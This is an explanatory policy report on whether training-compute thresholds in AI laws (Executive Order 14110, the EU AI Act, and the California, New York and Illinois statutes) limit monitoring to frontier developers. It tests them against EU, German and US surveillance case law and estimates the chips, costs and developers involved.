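# Can training-compute thresholds confine AI monitoring to frontier developers?

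## What a training-compute threshold is and why it is offered as a limit on monitoring

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Since 2023 the United States federal government, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois have adopted thresholds, most of them at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The duties are mainly to test models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Very few companies train models on that scale, so supporters also argue that thresholds protect civil liberties by letting a government watch those few closely and leave nearly everyone else alone.

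### How developers train a model and count the operations

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, computers run data (mostly text, for a chatbot) through the model and adjust the parameters little by little to improve its outputs. A training run is one such job from start to finish. The largest is usually pre-training, which uses a broad mass of data. Developers then adjust the model further through fine-tuning, which uses smaller and more specialised datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this development phase from deployment, when many copies of the finished model answer users' requests. Only the compute used in development counts toward a training-compute threshold.

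*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work that performs 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week that comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the total for a training run is that figure times the number of chips and the number of weeks. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 530,000 chip-weeks, such as 41,000 chips running nonstop for three months. Real runs fall short of peak speed and newer chips are several times faster, so this is only a rough guide.

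Few organisations own that much hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do, and as cloud providers they rent out time on their machines. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, and several of them train on rented machines. The cloud providers also serve hospitals, start-ups and students who rent a single chip for an afternoon, and they keep usage records on all of these customers.

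### The main thresholds in law

The duties below for the two oldest thresholds follow Heim and Koessler's description. For the states, the sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote that state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois dates come from the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature.

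| Law | Threshold | Main duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 FLOP; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the federal government of current and planned training; report how the company protects the model's weights; share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour | Revoked January 2025 |
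| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft and attack | Duties for these models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | All frontier developers: publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones: publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
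| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay toward the cost of oversight | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay for a yearly independent audit | Signed 6 July 2026; disclosure from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

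The three state laws resemble one another because the later two borrowed from the first. New York's original text differed markedly from California's until an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line (IAPP, *The new frontier*). Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the laws look intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. John Bailey compares the three in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The choice of whom to cover is still open, though. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists it among the design decisions California now faces. A recent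 federal order on voluntary oversight of frontier models sets no numerical threshold and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

The covered group is the set of developers to whom a duty applies. Under the state laws, a developer joins this group when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, before the run reaches that total. The laws also apply a size test of $500 million in revenue, which only determines who has the heavier duties. A company below that size that trains a frontier model must still publish a report on the model and notify the state of incidents.

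The group the EU covers is less clearly defined. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and that the European Commission can also classify a model that way by its own decision. He expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited staff a clear rule for where to look.

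Executive Order 14110 also separately required anyone with a computing cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second to report it, whatever they used it for. This threshold measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A cluster of exactly that speed could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

These laws mostly give governments information about companies and models. New York's disclosure statement is a small exception, since a privately held developer must list everyone who owns five percent or more of it or has done so in the past five years. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to read what its users type, although a duty to report incidents gives it a reason to watch how people use the model.

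### The proportionality test

"Proportionate", the word supporters use for a threshold, has a technical meaning in law. European courts, and constitutional courts in many other countries, use a four-step proportionality test to decide whether a measure may interfere with a right such as privacy. First, the measure must have a legitimate aim, and preventing attacks that kill many people plainly is one. Second, it must serve that aim, so the models above the threshold must be, by and large, the ones that could do the damage. Third, if a less intrusive measure would work as well, the government must use that one. Fourth, the benefit must justify the interference with rights, which depends on how many people the measure affects, how much it reveals about them and how likely it is to prevent the harm. A measure must pass all four steps. American courts mostly apply different doctrines, so a judge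 in Sacramento would not go through these steps in this form, but they are still a good way to examine the supporters' claim. Surveillance case law also sets requirements for what counts as targeted.

### The defence as an argument

Set out as premises, the case for thresholds as a limit on monitoring goes like this:

1. A model needs a very large amount of training compute before it is dangerous enough to justify monitoring.
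2. Only a few developers can afford that much compute.
3. A duty that applies only above that amount leaves everyone else alone.
4. So the interference with privacy is narrow.

Heim and Koessler link compute to danger through scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Fewer errors tend to go with more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. They add that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Still, they call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. Executive Order 14110 evidently reflects the same concern, since its threshold for biological models is a thousand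 times lower than its general one.

This weakness affects how much monitoring a threshold can support. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that identifies which models regulators should ask about and triggers a duty on companies to study the risks. They do not want compute alone to determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. A notification duty places little burden on a company, so a rough filter may be good enough. If the same threshold were used to decide whose systems an inspector could enter, or whose customers a company had to watch, the second and third steps of the proportionality test would be much harder to pass.

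The claim about cost is better supported, at least at 10^26 FLOP. The cost of compute is roughly proportional to the amount used, and almost no organisation can afford tens of thousands of specialised chips. The number of developers above the threshold has to be counted, and it changes from year to year.

Compute thresholds exempt everyone else from the duties. A company that trains only small models does not have to report to California under SB 53. It is much less clear that thresholds also spare everyone else from monitoring, and the argument has to show that they do to reach a conclusion about privacy.

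### Sparing burden and sparing privacy

Much of the praise for thresholds is about limiting the burden of regulation. Heim and Koessler list "cost-tracking" among the useful features of training compute, because compute rises with spending and so lets regulators focus on the richest actors and burden smaller ones less. The California Legislature gives the same reason in its findings, where it wants to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Caputo comes somewhat closer to addressing privacy. He argues that when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, governments could keep regulatory burdens on big companies and off users, and he wants whatever comes next to protect fundamental rights. But his point about users is that they have little to comply with, which does not settle whether anyone examines what they do.

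Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy first among the unintended consequences of governing AI through compute. To reduce the dangers, they propose five guardrails, the first of which is to exclude small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute from governance. This goes further than a statutory threshold, which can exempt small developers from every duty while still letting officials or cloud providers inspect their usage to confirm that they are small. Excluding small-scale compute from governance altogether would rule out that inspection too. Sastry and colleagues also seem to doubt that a size limit is enough, since their next guardrail is research into privacy-preserving practices and technologies, which would be less urgent if it were.

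Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any customer who uses more than 10^26 FLOP. A student who rents two chips has no form to fill in, but the provider must total her usage to know that she is below the threshold. It may also have to confirm her identity so that she cannot split the work between two accounts. Although she is outside the covered group, she is still part of the screened group, meaning everyone whose compute use must be examined to find out who is covered.

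How much this matters depends on what the examination involves. Providers already record usage for billing, and adding up those records reveals little, but inspecting the work itself to see whether a customer is training a model or forecasting the weather reveals much more. Sastry and colleagues discuss several illustrative policies, including required reports of training compute from cloud providers and "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", a phrase which implies that ordinary workload monitoring would threaten privacy. Some critics go further and argue that compute rules cannot work without mass monitoring.

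A rule can also burden many people with little effect on privacy. If every small developer had to publish a one-page description of its model, thousands of people would have extra paperwork, but almost nobody's private life would be more exposed. A duty on a single company can affect a vast number of people if it requires the company to check what its users do, so a short list of covered developers does not prove that the monitoring is narrow. A large firm's ability to pay is a good reason to make it bear the costs of compliance, but it does not make the firm's search of someone's records any less of a search.

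So the defence depends on two conditions that the burden argument does not establish. First, the government must be able to find the covered group without examining many people outside it, or at least without learning much about them. Second, the duties on the covered group must concern its models and safety practices, with little reach into the lives of its users. Judging by the duties in the table, the existing state laws do reasonably well on the second condition. On the first, New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement themselves. This keeps the screened group small as long as developers are honest about their totals, but a developer who wants to avoid the law is the least likely to file.

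### Where the argument is weakest

Even with those two facts in place, the defence has weak points. One is threshold erosion, the weakening of the link between a fixed threshold and the models it was meant to catch. Heim and Koessler expect better algorithms to gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which undermines the claim that danger needs large compute. They also expect cheaper computing to bring less wealthy actors above a given threshold, which undermines the claim that few can afford it. Another weak point is that training compute does not capture the ability that "reasoning" systems gain by doing more computation when they answer, as Caputo pointed out in January 2025. He also thought pre-training might be reaching its limits, which other researchers disputed at the time, but his point about reasoning systems does not depend on that.

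Aggregation means adding up compute from several runs, models, accounts or providers to decide whether a developer has passed the threshold. Under the three state laws, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes after the original run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often after someone else has trained it. The privacy problem is worst when a developer splits its work between two cloud providers. Neither sees the total, so somebody has to combine records from both, and that person cannot know in advance which customers' records to combine.

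The last is lowering the threshold. If smaller runs can produce dangerous models, the obvious response is a smaller figure. Heim and Koessler name better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, though they also give reasons to raise it. The California Legislature has also found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Each reduction covers more developers and makes them harder to distinguish from ordinary users of computing. About forty A100 chips running at full speed for three months would reach 10^23 FLOP, the old federal figure for biological models, and a well-funded university laboratory can rent that many.

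## What surveillance law requires before monitoring counts as targeted

The most detailed rules on what makes monitoring targeted come from European disputes over telephone records. Monitoring is targeted if a law limits it in advance, by an objective criterion, to people or activities linked to the monitoring's aim. General monitoring covers everyone who uses a service, whether or not they have a link to that aim. The disputes were about police and intelligence work, so they apply to compute thresholds only by analogy. But the practical difficulty is much the same, because officials want to find a few people and have to decide whose records to search.

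### General and targeted retention in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, developed the distinction in four judgments. All four concern laws that make phone and internet companies store traffic data (who contacted whom, when and for how long) and location data (where the device was), but not what people say or write, in case the police need the data later. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down a directive that required this storage throughout the EU. It took the same approach to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it listed the measures that governments may still use. It restated these rulings in *GD v Commissioner of the Garda Siochana and Others* (2022), which arose from a murder.

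In the case of G.D., the Court of Justice found that EU law forbids requiring companies to keep everyone's phone and internet data to fight serious crime. The facts made a strong case for keeping it. The victim disappeared in August 2012, and nobody found the remains until September 2013. Irish law required companies to keep every customer's phone data for two years and internet data for one, and the trial court that convicted G.D. admitted such data as evidence. Ireland's Supreme Court told the Court of Justice that, in its view, only general retention works against serious crime, because the police often have no suspect or place in mind beforehand.

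Under this reasoning, making a company keep someone's records interferes with that person's privacy even if the records are not sensitive, the person suffers no inconvenience and the police never look at them. Looking is a further interference that needs its own justification, so strict rules on access cannot justify a law that makes companies keep everybody's data. A promise that officials will open only the files of customers above a compute threshold would therefore not justify requiring cloud providers to compile files on all their customers.

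The court rejected general retention because the policy covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to serious crime, however indirect or remote. Retention must instead rest on objective criteria that connect the data with the aim. The court accepted that fighting serious crime is of the utmost importance and that effective policing may depend heavily on modern techniques, but found that this does not make general retention necessary. It also held that difficulty in defining the targets does not justify turning an exception into the rule.

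A law can target monitoring in several ways, including by person and by place. It can select people whom the authorities have already identified, on objective and non-discriminatory grounds, as a threat to public or national security, such as people under investigation or with a serious conviction and a high risk of reoffending. *La Quadrature du Net* (Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18) also allows data retention limited "according to the categories of persons concerned or using a geographical criterion". The places can include districts with a high average rate of serious crime, as well as airports, stations, ports and tollbooth areas. Companies may then keep the data of everyone who uses a phone there, even if the police have no specific sign that anyone is planning a crime. The authorities must change the list of places when the circumstances that justified it change, and the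 measure can last only as long as strictly necessary.

So targeted retention can cover a great many innocent people. Retention at an airport counts as targeted even though nearly everyone is there to catch a flight, because an objective feature of the airport connects it with the aim of the retention and the measure stops at the airport's boundary. The court also left national legislatures free to use criteria other than persons and places, as long as they do not reintroduce general retention by doing so. A training-compute threshold could plausibly be one such criterion.

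Some kinds of data need no targeting. Governments may require companies to keep the civil identity of all their users, and may require anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card to show official documents. They may also require general retention of the internet addresses from which people connect, for a limited period and under strict conditions. This helps the case for a know-your-customer rule, which obliges a provider to verify and record who its customers are. Requiring cloud companies to check identity documents would closely resemble the SIM-card rule. Recording what each customer does afterwards is a different matter, because the court objected to general retention of traffic and location data on the grounds that they reveal so much about people, including their daily habits, movements, social relationships, and sometimes health or political opinions.

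The court ranks a government's aims, with national security above serious crime and serious crime above crime in general. Its press release on the 2020 judgment, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), states the general ban and an exception for governments facing a serious threat to national security. Such a government may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and it must be supported by sufficiently concrete circumstances. In the Irish case, the European Commission argued that particularly serious crime should count as a national security threat, but the court disagreed because the risk of serious crime is general and permanent.

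Someone who wanted to monitor all large-scale computing could try to use this exception, since an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would threaten national security. But an ongoing worry that some future model will be dangerous looks more like the permanent risk that the court found insufficient. Evidence that a particular group was training a weapon-design model would be much stronger, and would also make monitoring everyone unnecessary.

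Authorities may normally use retained data only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. The Danish government wanted its police to fight serious crime with data that companies had kept because of a national security threat, and the court refused for this reason. A court or an independent body must also approve a reasoned request before the police get access, so a senior officer in the same force cannot approve it.

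This case law does not bind a compute rule directly, because most of it interprets a directive on publicly available electronic communications services, and renting out processors does not obviously count as such a service. The general rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still matter, but a court would have more discretion. The subject remains contested even for phone records, where EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reports that stakeholders are divided over a new EU law on data retention.

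### When a check finds nothing

Applying a compute rule might mean examining thousands of customers and clearing nearly all of them. Germany and the United States differ greatly on whether the cleared customers have suffered any interference at all.

Police in Bavaria used hidden devices to read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with police databases. If a plate did not match, the system deleted it within moments. If it matched, an officer checked the image and deleted the record if the system had misread the plate. A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop the police from scanning his car. He lost in three administrative courts, the last of which held that neither a non-match nor a false match interfered with his rights.

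Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), by five votes to two, that a number plate scan interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate it records, including those whose plates produce no match. This overturned the court's 2008 decision. The majority reasoned that the police intend to check every passing car, since the measure would otherwise be useless, and that each driver may continue unhindered only because the records contain nothing against him. The court kept an exception for data that a system picks up incidentally, for purely technical reasons, and deletes at once without anyone having an interest in them. A cloud provider that adds up a customer's usage to see whether she is above a threshold would struggle to fit this exception, because it adds up the usage in order to check her.

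An interference can still be lawful, and most of the Bavarian scheme survived. The court thought the interference less serious because number plates are public, the comparison takes seconds, and nobody ever sees the deleted data. But the scans were secret and affected an indefinite number of people who had given no reason for suspicion, which made it more serious. On balance, the court allowed scans that protect interests of at least considerable weight, such as life, liberty, the security of the state or valuable property. It objected that the law let police scan to avert any danger, however minor, that it allowed border-related scans on major roads throughout Bavaria, and that it did not require police to document their reasons. The court also limited comparisons to database entries relevant to the purpose of the scan.

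The court distinguished ordinary speed cameras, which measure every car but record a plate only when a driver breaks the limit. Law-abiding drivers suffer no interference, because the camera never identifies them. The day after the court published its decision, the data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony called for the immediate shutdown of a pilot system that checked drivers' average speed along a stretch of road (LfD Niedersachsen, *Landesbeauftragte fordert*, 2019). An average-speed system has to recognise the same car at two points, so it must record every driver's plate. She argued that the ruling had removed the pilot's legal basis and that the legislature would have to act.

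Measuring training compute is more like measuring a car's average speed. Compute accumulates over weeks or months, so a provider can calculate the total only by linking a customer's sessions to one another. A rule based on the speed of a cluster, like the one in Executive Order 14110, works more like an ordinary speed camera, because a provider can see that a cluster is large without following anyone over time. Cluster speed is a less precise guide to who is training a frontier model, but checking it involves far fewer people's records.

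In the American cases, the Supreme Court reached a different result by considering what a check can reveal. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, who tested a trace of it chemically. The Court held that a test that can show only whether a substance is cocaine compromises no legitimate interest in privacy, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding cocaine. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same idea to a police dog that sniffed a car during a traffic stop and led officers to marijuana. On this approach, an innocent person whom the dog ignores has not been searched. The Court distinguished heat sensors aimed at a house, which can also reveal lawful activity. Justice Souter objected in dissent that dogs make mistakes, so an alert can lead the police to open the luggage of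 someone who has done nothing wrong.

This reasoning could support a compute rule only if the check were narrowly designed. California allows developers to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP as long as they make the required filings, so a check that identifies everyone who has trained one reveals lawful activity. The closest equivalent to the drug-sniffing dog would be a system that reported to officials only those customers who had passed the threshold and not filed. A monthly usage report on every customer reveals far more, and so does any inspection that distinguishes AI training from weather forecasting. Souter's objection also applies, since a weather service running a huge simulation might trigger an alert and then have to show officials its work to clear itself.

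### Forty targets and half a billion records

American constitutional law gives fairly weak protection to records that customers leave with companies, although the Supreme Court strengthened it for phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Congress has therefore set many of the limits by statute. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 is the clearest attempt to require targeting through a statutory definition. Congress passed it after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

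The Act banned bulk collection. To obtain phone records on an ongoing basis, the government had to give a court a "specific selection term", defined for this purpose as a term, such as a phone number, that specifically identifies an individual, an account or a personal device. It also needed a reasonable suspicion, based on facts it could state, that the number was linked to international terrorism. With the court's approval, phone companies handed over records of calls to and from that number (the first hop), then records for each number that had been in contact with it (the second hop). If a target has called 100 numbers and each of those has called 100 others, one order can reach 10,000 more phones.

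The official figures for three years of the programme are as follows.

| Year | Court orders | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434 million |

That is about 13 million records per target in 2017. The same calculation would be misleading for 2018 because some of that year's records came from orders the court approved in 2017. The totals also overstate the number of people involved because they include duplicates and marketing firms' numbers. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reports that the NSA collected records on more than 19 million different phone numbers in 2018.

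Just Security, in *The Intel Community's Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers*, noted that the number of call records more than tripled between 2016 and 2017 while the number of targets fell slightly, and doubted that the reform was working as Congress intended. PCLOB accepts that the volume was large but does not regard the programme as bulk collection, and it stresses how little each record contained. The Act excluded the content of calls, customers' names and addresses, financial information and location, which left mainly phone and device numbers and the time and length of calls.

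The selection term seems to have narrowed who could become a target while doing almost nothing to limit how many people ended up in the database. In 2018 the NSA discovered that phone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme since 2015, and the government later suspended the programme.

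As these figures illustrate, a short list of covered developers does not prove that monitoring is narrow. To decide how narrow a compute rule is, a judge needs to count everyone whose records it brings in.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is based on rights to property and free expression and does not focus specifically on surveillance. Under the Act, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes, and so infringes those rights, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, a defence of such laws by the James Madison Institute, a think tank, describes Montana as the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute.

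The Act's definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography. Government actions include laws, regulations, permits, tests and administrative practices. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Examples in the Act include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances that data centres cause. An earlier draft before the Montana Legislature required an interest in public health or safety. The final text dropped those words, which probably gives the state somewhat more room. The preamble also acknowledges that industry leaders worry about high risks from some uses of powerful computing.

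If Montana's regulators required a permit for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, they would have to meet this test. The threshold would help them show narrow tailoring, since nearly every resident could compute as before. They would still have to show that a milder rule, such as requiring companies to publish a safety plan, would not work as well. A disclosure law like California's might not trigger the test, because a company that has to publish a report can still train any model.

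The Act does less for people below the threshold, because it protects the use of computers, and someone whose provider counts her chip hours can still use the chips. Requiring identity documents before she could rent any would more plausibly count as a restriction. *Right to compute* in the Montana Code Annotated (2025) is in a chapter about state agency actions that affect private property, which fits a reading of the Act as mainly about government interference with owners and much less about who sees their records. The Act also binds only state and local government and does not affect federal law. And one legislature cannot usually bind the next, so a later Montana statute could set a compute threshold and exempt it from the Act, unless the courts agreed with the legislature that the right comes from the state constitution.

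### Five questions for a compute threshold

The cases and statutes suggest five questions to ask about any rule that uses a threshold:

1. Does an objective criterion, set in advance, determine whom the rule reaches?
2. What connects that criterion with the aim of the rule?
3. How many people does the rule affect, including those whom someone examines and clears?
4. What happens to the records of people who turn out to be below the threshold?
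5. What else can officials do with the records?

A compute threshold does very well as a targeting criterion. The statute sets a FLOP count, so a company can work out for itself whether it is covered, and can check and dispute the calculation. Coverage depends on what the company does and how much computing capacity it has, and nobody needs to suspect it of anything, which removes much of the scope for prejudice. The Court of Justice approved average crime rates as a basis for choosing places partly because they have nothing to do with discriminatory factors, and the same is true of FLOP. The government also does not need secret intelligence about a company to cover it.

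Because a compute threshold does not depend on suspicion, it has a weaker link to the aim of monitoring. Police have some evidence about a suspect, but almost all a regulator knows about a developer above 10^26 FLOP is that its model is large, and Heim and Koessler themselves describe the statistical connection between size and danger as imperfect. An indirect link can be enough under EU law, so this should not rule out light duties, but it becomes harder to defend as the duties become more intrusive. Police can also clear a suspect, whereas a company above the threshold can clear itself only by training smaller models and may remain under supervision for as long as it is in business. Targeted places must be revised when circumstances change, which suggests that a legislature would have to revise the threshold in the same way.

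Most of the difficulty lies in the number of people affected. A rule that relies on developers to file is about as targeted as monitoring can be, but once providers have to look for developers who did not file, the screened group may include every cloud customer. A phone company can tell which phones are near an airport from the masts they connect to, without examining phones elsewhere in the country, but nobody can tell which customers are above 10^26 FLOP without some measurement of the others.

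How much that matters depends on how sensitive the data is. A monthly total of chip hours is probably closer to the identity records that EU law allows companies to keep on everyone than to a year of location data. Many customers are also companies, which have weaker claims to a private life than individuals do. But a log of a hospital's or journalist's workloads could be at least as sensitive as a call record.

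Deleting non-matches quickly helps, although on the German view it reduces the interference without eliminating it. Cloud providers will keep usage records anyway because they need them for billing, but the law can control extra copies made for compliance and files that combine records from several providers. If a combined file is deleted as soon as it shows that a customer is far below the threshold, the monitoring has affected her very little. The case for the rule is much weaker if the file stays on a government server for five years, and the trouble with the American phone records shows how hard it can be to sort out a mixed database afterwards.

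Later use may be the easiest of the five to overlook. A threshold does not settle what the records are for, though it can appear to because it settles who is covered. Usage totals that providers collected to find frontier developers would also interest tax inspectors, copyright owners and officials who enforce export controls. Under the approach of the Court of Justice, a government that justified collecting data by the danger of mass-casualty attacks could not then use it for ordinary law enforcement. The German court reached a similar result for licence plates, allowing a new use only for aims important enough to have justified the original scan.

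### Thresholds as licensing of hazardous sites

One could object that surveillance law is the wrong comparison. Governments regularly inspect chemical plants, restaurants and lorries without suspecting anyone, and hardly anybody calls it surveillance. On this reading, a compute threshold is like the quantity of a dangerous substance that brings a site under safety law. The EU's Seveso III directive, for example, applies to sites that hold at least 10 tonnes of chlorine. Their operators must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. Heavier duties, including a safety report, apply from 25 tonnes. The AI laws are clearly similar and also have two tiers.

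The German licence-plate decision gives this reading some legal support. The court held that searches for particular people or objects generally need specific grounds, but that measures directed at risky activities or special sources of danger may do without them, because people who engage in such activities have a special responsibility toward the public. It gave random roadside checks and many inspections in environmental and commercial law as examples, and thought that scanning plates to find uninsured cars might qualify too. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model that could help someone attack a power grid seems a reasonable candidate for that kind of responsibility.

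Chlorine is dangerous wherever it is, but the danger from computing comes from the model it produces, which is why the AI laws apply only to compute used for training. Spending 10^26 operations on climate simulation threatens nobody. Chemical plants are also fairly easy to find. Inspectors can see the tanks, and suppliers know who buys chlorine by the tonne, so nobody has to search ordinary households' purchases to find unregistered sites. Computing leaves fewer outward signs, especially when a developer rents it, although a very large data centre is hard to hide.

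The licensing comparison is therefore strong for the covered group but weak for the screened group. The German court described a special responsibility of people who take part in the risky activity. All drivers do, which is why the court could imagine scanning every car for insurance. A student who rents two chips for a university project is not doing anything risky in the ordinary sense, so she has taken on no such responsibility. A rule that examines her usage needs to meet the requirements for surveillance, even if the developer's own duties do not. The comparison also weakens when a covered developer has to watch its customers closely. A safety inspector may check a plant's valves without a particular suspicion, but that does not entitle the inspector to read the letters of the plant's customers.

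## Counting the developers above the threshold and the users below it

How narrowly a compute rule applies depends partly on how many companies have duties under it and how many people it exempts. The number of companies covered depends on the chips and money needed to reach the threshold.

### From operations to chips and dollars

Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and running time overestimates the compute used, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. A better estimate also multiplies by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. EU guidance includes this method, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of AI models, applies it stage by stage. In one small fine-tuning stage, 16 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent utilisation, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20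 FLOP.

A second method estimates training compute without information about hardware. If a model uses all of its parameters on every token (the fragments of words it processes), training takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each parameter and token, training takes roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about twice that much arithmetic to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore pass 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. For those, P is the number in use, so a model with a great many parameters can still be well below the threshold.

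Both methods depend on what counts as one operation. Chips usually do the multiplication and the addition in a single combined step, which the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) counts as two operations. A developer who counted it as one could report 6 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 1.2 × 10^26. A statute that refers only to "operations" leaves a little room for the lower count, though industry practice is to count two.

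The table below converts 10^26 FLOP into hardware and rent. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and the B200 is a newer one with the peak given above. The 65 percent utilisation follows from the totals in *Thomson*, whose largest model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 88,000 B200-hours. The rents are round assumptions, since customers who need thousands of chips negotiate their own prices.

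| Chip and utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for a 100-day run | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Rent at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% | 69 million | 29,000 | $139 million | $278 million |
| B200 at 30% | 41 million | 17,000 | $82 million | $165 million |
| B200 at 65% | 19 million | 8,000 | $38 million | $76 million |

These numbers scale in proportion to compute, so reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as much, or about 800 chips and $4 million on the most favourable assumptions. Eight chips and about $38,000 would be enough for 10^23 FLOP.

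The cost of renting compute for one successful run leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments, data and salaries, so a developer's whole programme costs several times more. Even so, a 10^26 FLOP run is no longer a large expense for a leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The most expensive run in the table would have cost less than 3 percent of that.

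Many large companies could spend $80 million to pass the threshold, and so could a well-funded start-up, which weakens the premise that only a few developers can afford it. If few of them train models at this scale, the reason is probably a mix of scarce chips, scarce engineers and no business case for building a model when they can rent a better one. The threshold may still cover only a small group, but that group could grow without anyone having to overcome a financial barrier.

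### How many developers are above it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made the only official American estimate in its 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or held a very fast computing cluster. It estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded these thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that no or virtually no models in use had reached the lowest reporting threshold. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

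The Bureau's range starts at zero, which is surprisingly vague given that in January 2024 it had already sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were developing such models. The Bureau may have been protecting their answers, which it treats as confidential. The estimate also combines developers of large models with owners of large clusters, and a company can own a large cluster without training a large model. It counts only people and organisations in the United States and the foreign branches of American ones. It leaves out biological models, which would have had their own survey.

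The number of companies filing reports could also have exceeded the number above the thresholds at any one time. After its first report, a company would have continued filing until seven quarters after its last qualifying activity, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to declare. The Bureau never tested its estimate against filings under the rule, because President Trump revoked the underlying executive order.

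For the EU threshold, the best public count is by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the compute behind published models. It lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest of them from mid-2025. They come from 12 developers:

- OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five.
- Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu have two each.
- Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

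Three companies account for 19 of the 33 models, but the full list of developers includes a Saudi oil company, a French start-up and three Chinese firms.

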